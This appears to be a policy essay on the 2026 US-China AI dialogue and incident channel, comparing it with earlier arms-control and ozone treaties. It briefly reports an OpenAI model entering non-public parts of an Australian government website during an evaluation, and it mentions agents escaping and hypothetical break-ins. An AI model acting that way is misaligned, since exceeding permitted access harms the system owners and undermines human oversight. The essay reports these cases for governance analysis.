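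A fixed limit on the size of training runs would restrict the United States more than China, because it would leave more American computing power unused. A limit on the growth of computing power would instead make it harder for China to catch up. Negotiators could try to balance the two, perhaps by letting China expand its computing power to an agreed level. They would first need accurate figures on both countries' computing power, and neither country has agreed to let inspectors collect them.

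American export controls are meant to preserve this gap. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened them again. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

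Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept the controls out of the discussion when they proposed the incident channel in September. That was sensible for a narrow agreement, but a global body would find it hard to avoid the subject, because China and many developing countries want such a body to widen access to AI, while the United States regards control of the best chips as a matter of national security.

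An offer to relax the controls might also win fewer concessions from China than Washington expects. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, but his account is consistent with the view in China, reported by Asia Times, that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. As China's own chips improve, it will concede less in return for American ones.

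### Military uses and secrecy

Governments have so far left military AI out of the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO. This made the bodies easier to create. Leaving it out works for bodies that discuss evidence or train officials, but would not work for an inspectorate, because one data centre can serve both civilian and military users.

In October 2025 the United States announced that it was integrating AI into its armed forces, which shows why neither power would easily open such a site. It expected AI to give commanders a better picture of a battlefield and reduce unintended harm. In the same statement, it predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. A government that believes this has a reason to support research on verification, even if it rejects a global authority over AI.

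Fear of theft is another reason for secrecy. By May 2026, Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). An American official who believes this will not want Chinese experts to have access to American models. Even a smaller step, such as warning Beijing that a model had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, might require Washington to reveal what the model could do or the flaw itself.

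Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting by sharing technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. He warns that distrust could slow even that (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The network of government testing institutes already shares evaluation methods, but it does not include China.

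### Private companies and the pace of change

Private companies own most frontier AI, so no government can simply promise how the technology will develop. In Cold War nuclear talks, each side negotiated about weapons it owned. A US-China agreement on AI would need American laws or contracts to bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers.

The companies are not currently the main opponents of international cooperation. Microsoft and Meta both took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, though the American government stayed away. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for more private investment in AI infrastructure for countries that lack it. Meta supported cooperation between governments and companies but encouraged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan. CSIS notes that taking part in such events can improve a company's reputation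 and bring it business.

A year later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for stricter regulation of frontier AI, while Trump was rejecting it. If the companies are sincere, the American government is now a larger obstacle than they are.

Private ownership creates a more immediate problem for any system of warnings. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. A government can warn others about an incident like this only after the company has noticed it and reported it to that government. An incident channel between governments therefore needs an accompanying duty for companies to report incidents.

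Rapid progress makes all of this harder, but it also gives governments a reason to start. News of the planned US-China dialogue came out on 21 July, and by mid-November the public still did not know which incidents the new channel would cover. By the Scientific Panel's faster estimate, the software tasks that AI agents can complete could have doubled in length in those almost four months. However, the governments might not have agreed to a channel at all without that summer's incidents. Rapid progress is a serious obstacle to detailed rules but a smaller one to a contact point and a list of telephone numbers, which two ministries could set up in a week.

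### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said that summit brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries.

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described it as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The officials were there for trade talks, which China's commerce ministry later said included the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, because the two governments meet often about trade.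 It could also put the AI talks at risk if a dispute over tariffs or rare earths interrupted the trade talks.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

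Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the United States and China had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's list does not use the term. Many researchers reserve it for systems that do not yet exist, so unless the two countries agree on a single definition, an official could avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by arguing that the model involved was not superintelligent.

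The wording also has a larger gap, because neither list obliges the two governments to send anything through the channel they agreed to establish. Berkowitz pointed out that it is also unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose.

Bessent gave more detail on the American plans on 10 November. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments also planned to share good practices for testing models. China's public summary did not list these subjects. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development.

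By November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's exchange. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It is unclear whether they counted this as the promised exchange or whether officials held another meeting that month.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was still a change from September, when he had said that both countries opposed guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

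The next day Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second.

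Neither version explains what "involved" means. The word could cover a commander who studies each target and, in a weaker sense, one who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

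| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Missing from the public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | In writing, as the "SI Dialogue" | In writing, as the "AI Dialogue" | An agreed agenda and a record of the November exchange |
| Incident channel | In writing, for "SI incidents" | In writing, for "AI incidents" | Who staffs it, what to report and what follows an alert |
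| Military crisis communication | Confirmed in September | In writing, as a memorandum to conclude "as soon as possible" | The memorandum's terms, including whether it covers AI |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's television interview | No specific mechanism | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting | A text, definitions and any way to check |

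None of these commitments is a treaty, and either government could abandon them without breaking international law. They may still be useful. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel could do this only if both sides knew how to interpret its messages. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a prompt warning might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed the break-in was an accident.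 The two governments could practise with invented incidents.

### A step towards a global body or a substitute for one?

China presents its talks with the United States as part of a wider international effort. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). There is a good argument for starting with China and the United States, because any limit on frontier AI would need both, and other countries could later adopt a definition or testing method that the two had already tried.

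The American government has shown no interest in that second stage. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The September commitments on AI do not mention the UN, other countries or a wider agreement. Washington can get warnings from its closest competitor through a private channel without giving anyone else a vote. If the channel works well, the United States will have even less reason to join a global body.

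China might also come to prefer the private arrangement. Talks between the two leaders give China equal standing with the United States, which a large assembly does not. It can keep supporting the UN in public, since that requires little of it, while settling the most sensitive questions with Washington. Developing countries would then have China's support for their general demands but no part in the decisions that affect them most.

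An arrangement between only the US and China would leave other countries exposed. Through a US-China channel, Australia would learn nothing about an American model inside one of its government's systems, Kenya would get no help obtaining computing power, and Brazil would not find out whether a model its hospitals use is safe. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Both dangers could reach any country, so agreed protocols would work better if other governments adopted them too.

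Talks between the United States and China are probably a necessary first step toward limits on frontier AI, but they are a poor substitute for wider cooperation on incident reporting and access to AI. The talks could still serve both purposes if the two governments published their criteria for a serious incident and let other countries use them. Publishing them would reveal no secrets and would not require the United States to accept a global authority. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing on the criteria there would be more useful to other countries than another general statement about human control.

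## How have rival powers created international bodies before?

Despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA, drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together and joined treaties on ozone and biological weapons. A ban on chemical weapons followed soon after the Cold War ended. But the two powers could not agree on the most ambitious plan of the period, which would have put atomic energy under a world authority. The first dates in this table mark the official proposal or the start of formal talks.

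| Case | Began | Opened for signature | In force | How members check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (atomic energy) | June 1946 | Never | Never | A UN authority would have run the dangerous plants itself |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | At first, inspections only of projects it assisted or where governments asked |
| NPT | July 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | IAEA inspections in countries without nuclear weapons |
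| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | National reports, with no limits to check |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Yearly national data, and outside measurements of the air |
| Biological weapons | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | No inspections; complaints go to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | Inspections of stockpiles and factories |
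| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Not yet; draft due in late 2028 | – | Undecided |

### From the Baruch Plan to the nuclear treaty

In March 1946 a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. They thought inspections alone could not keep civilian material out of bombs, so the authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to negotiate, presented a tougher version in June. Under his plan, violators were sure to be punished, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

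Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that governments ban nuclear weapons, destroy them within three months, and work out how to enforce the ban afterwards, with the veto intact. Each plan put the other side's concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have begun by revealing its uranium and its facilities while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the United States wanted the Soviets to reveal the only two things they had to bargain with before it decided whether to go ahead.

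Neither side changed its position in six months of debate, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their state's survival. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

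President Eisenhower tried again in December 1953 with a proposal for an international atomic energy agency. In *Looking back*, David Fischer, who later wrote a history of the agency, recalls that its chief purpose was to reverse the arms race by having the two powers hand over nuclear material until neither had enough left for a knockout blow. But in May 1954 American diplomats told the Soviet Union that the agency was not meant to control atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union later dropped its demand that a promise not to use such weapons come before any talks on the agency.

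Agreement on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was much easier to reach because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to disarm or admit inspectors to its weapons plants. Other countries could expect help with civilian nuclear technology. Fischer notes that when the agency started work in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to happen soon. The IAEA gained most of its present inspection work only through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A weak body can therefore acquire stronger powers later, though for the IAEA this took more than a decade and a second treaty.

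By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. Both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting them, and the Soviet Union particularly feared that West Germany would. They drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, against opposition from China, Albania and Romania, according to Soviet documents described by the Wilson Center. Other governments won several amendments before more than 50 of them signed with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

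The superpowers kept their weapons, so most of the new restrictions fell on other countries. A US-Chinese agreement to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists would resemble this bargain. A limit on American and Chinese training runs would be closer to the Baruch Plan, because each side would have to restrain itself and let the other verify its compliance.

### Ozone

Talks on protecting the ozone layer began in January 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which several of them had already introduced at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its factories room to grow. Each group proposed the rule that would cost it least. In Vienna in March 1985 they settled for a convention on research and cooperation, with a promise to keep talking about limits.

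British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. American producers, who expected tighter rules at home, began to support international limits in 1986 because these would also bind their foreign competitors. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol started that December and took nine months.

The main parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, all got something from the agreement. The European Community could meet its limit on consumption jointly, and the Soviet Union could include output from factories it was already building in its baseline. Developing countries that used few CFCs got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for replacements. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

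Good substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Companies developed them faster once the treaty's limits guaranteed a market. Limits on AI might likewise create demand for safer training methods or better monitoring. But a company that switched to a CFC substitute could still sell refrigerators, while a developer of safer but weaker AI might lose its customers.

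The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Russia, which could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, received foreign money to close its factories. Governments report their own production, but outsiders can check it by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. An AI treaty could not be checked this way, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air that other countries could measure.

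### Biological and chemical weapons

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 because talks on chemical weapons were making little progress. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme the following year. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, and the United States did not insist on them because it was giving up little.

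The ban opened for signature less than four years after the British proposal. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Governments later spent more than six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating while exposing commercial and defence secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that adding obligations to the convention would be difficult today too. A weak treaty can therefore stay weak for decades, and the IAEA's later growth was not inevitable.

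The ban on chemical weapons took almost 13 years to negotiate. The United States had long demanded inspections and the Soviet Union had refused, but in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed to short-notice inspections that it could not refuse. American officials then became more worried about their own secrets, which suggests that negotiators may not learn how much inspection their own governments will accept until the other side agrees to it. Under the final treaty, a country can protect sensitive equipment during an inspection if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns.

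Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s, including its attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, made the danger of chemical weapons hard to ignore. The end of the Cold War also made agreement easier. Chemical companies took part in trial inspections and advised on protecting trade secrets, so inspectors and the industry already had some experience of each other when formal inspections began.

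The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again. Inspections gave other governments evidence of the cheating but did not stop it. The contrast with biological weapons favours inspection, but chemical stockpiles are also larger and easier to find, so inspection may not explain all of the difference.

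### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

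JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The compromise gives experts two years to draft rules but leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

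The chemical weapons talks took about as long, so 13 years of talks need not mean failure. But those negotiators were working towards a binding ban that both superpowers had said they wanted. The countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons see more to lose from a treaty. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software. The other governments could write a treaty by themselves, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the armies that worry them most.

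### Do treaties work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first broad statistical answer in the journal PNAS in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties involving more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties. *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties that exist.

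| Field | Average result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters, security | No significant effect in the intended direction |

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier defines enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that systems for complaints, oversight or transparency made no clear difference. An AI treaty with inspectors but no penalties would have oversight without enforcement, which makes it less promising.

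Treaties negotiated among a few countries also tended to do better than those with hundreds of participants, and treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. Larger groups may weaken a text to satisfy everyone. Effects were strongest around the time of signing. Poirier and Hoffman take this to suggest that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, but governments may instead sign when they already plan to change.

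These averages have serious limits. To compare results as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate.

A high Z, which is an effect divided by its standard error, is strong evidence that a treaty did something, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. An effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 gives a Z of 5, while an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of only 2. Even if a study finds no average effect, individual treaties may have succeeded, as the Montreal Protocol did.

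Countries also choose which treaties to join. Suppose 80 countries do not want nuclear weapons and 20 do. If only the 80 sign a treaty banning them, every member will comply even if the treaty changed nobody's plans. Compliance records can also understate a treaty's effect, because governments may write the toughest treaties for the hardest problems. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) adds that a treaty can attract countries that already intend to comply and still restrain them later.

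The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviewed 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. This is good evidence that the treaty helped, but members and non-members can't be matched exactly because governments hide their nuclear ambitions.

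### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, AI differs from nuclear weapons in having many civilian uses and private developers, and governments do not share a view of its danger as clear as the one Hiroshima gave them of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody knows of a similar point for AI. A country that is ahead in AI therefore has less reason to stop seeking more capability.

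Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, highlights the risk of plans that lock in one country's lead, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI also counts as a lesson for her. That is reasonable for generating ideas, but if both similarities and differences count as signs that the comparison is useful, its usefulness is no evidence that an AI treaty would succeed. Her selection also favours the comparison because she included only works that used nuclear history to derive insights for AI, so critics who thought the exercise pointless were less likely to appear.

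Comparing AI with earlier technologies is most helpful when the comparison is narrow. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in one of the works Hatz covers, judge possible limits on military AI by whether rivals would want them and could carry them out, including by checking compliance. The same questions apply to poison gas and CFCs, so using them doesn't require deciding whether AI resembles a nuclear bomb.

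### Which conditions hold for AI?

Agreement can be easier when there are few suppliers, a shared fear, a workable substitute or a visible disaster. The table gives a rough judgement of each case and leaves out the IAEA, whose founders did not have to give up any weapons.

| Case | Few suppliers | Shared fear | Workable substitute | Visible disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No agreement |
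| NPT | Yes | Yes | Partly: allies' protection and nuclear power | Yes | Treaty with inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | In development | Yes | Binding limits |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Yes: other weapons | No | Ban that the Soviet Union broke |
| Chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes: other weapons | Yes | Ban with inspections |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Partly: weapons under human control | No | Rules of undecided force |
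| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Talks and an incident channel |

Frontier AI has few suppliers, at least until a developer publishes a model. Fear of losing control of AI has grown in both Washington and Beijing, but they have not yet agreed on any specific limit. The escape of OpenAI's agents was a visible accident, though it frightened people far less than Hiroshima or Halabja. Neither country has a substitute for being ahead in AI, so that condition is missing altogether.

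On these four conditions, a limit on frontier AI looks more like the Baruch Plan than like any of the successes. Seven hand-picked cases cannot prove that a substitute is essential, and someone else might fill in several cells differently, but the cases do show the danger of studying only successes. In 1946, governments had just seen two cities destroyed and had a detailed plan to consider, yet the world's nuclear arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. A diplomat who knew only about the Montreal Protocol might still conclude that governments will come together after a bad enough AI accident.
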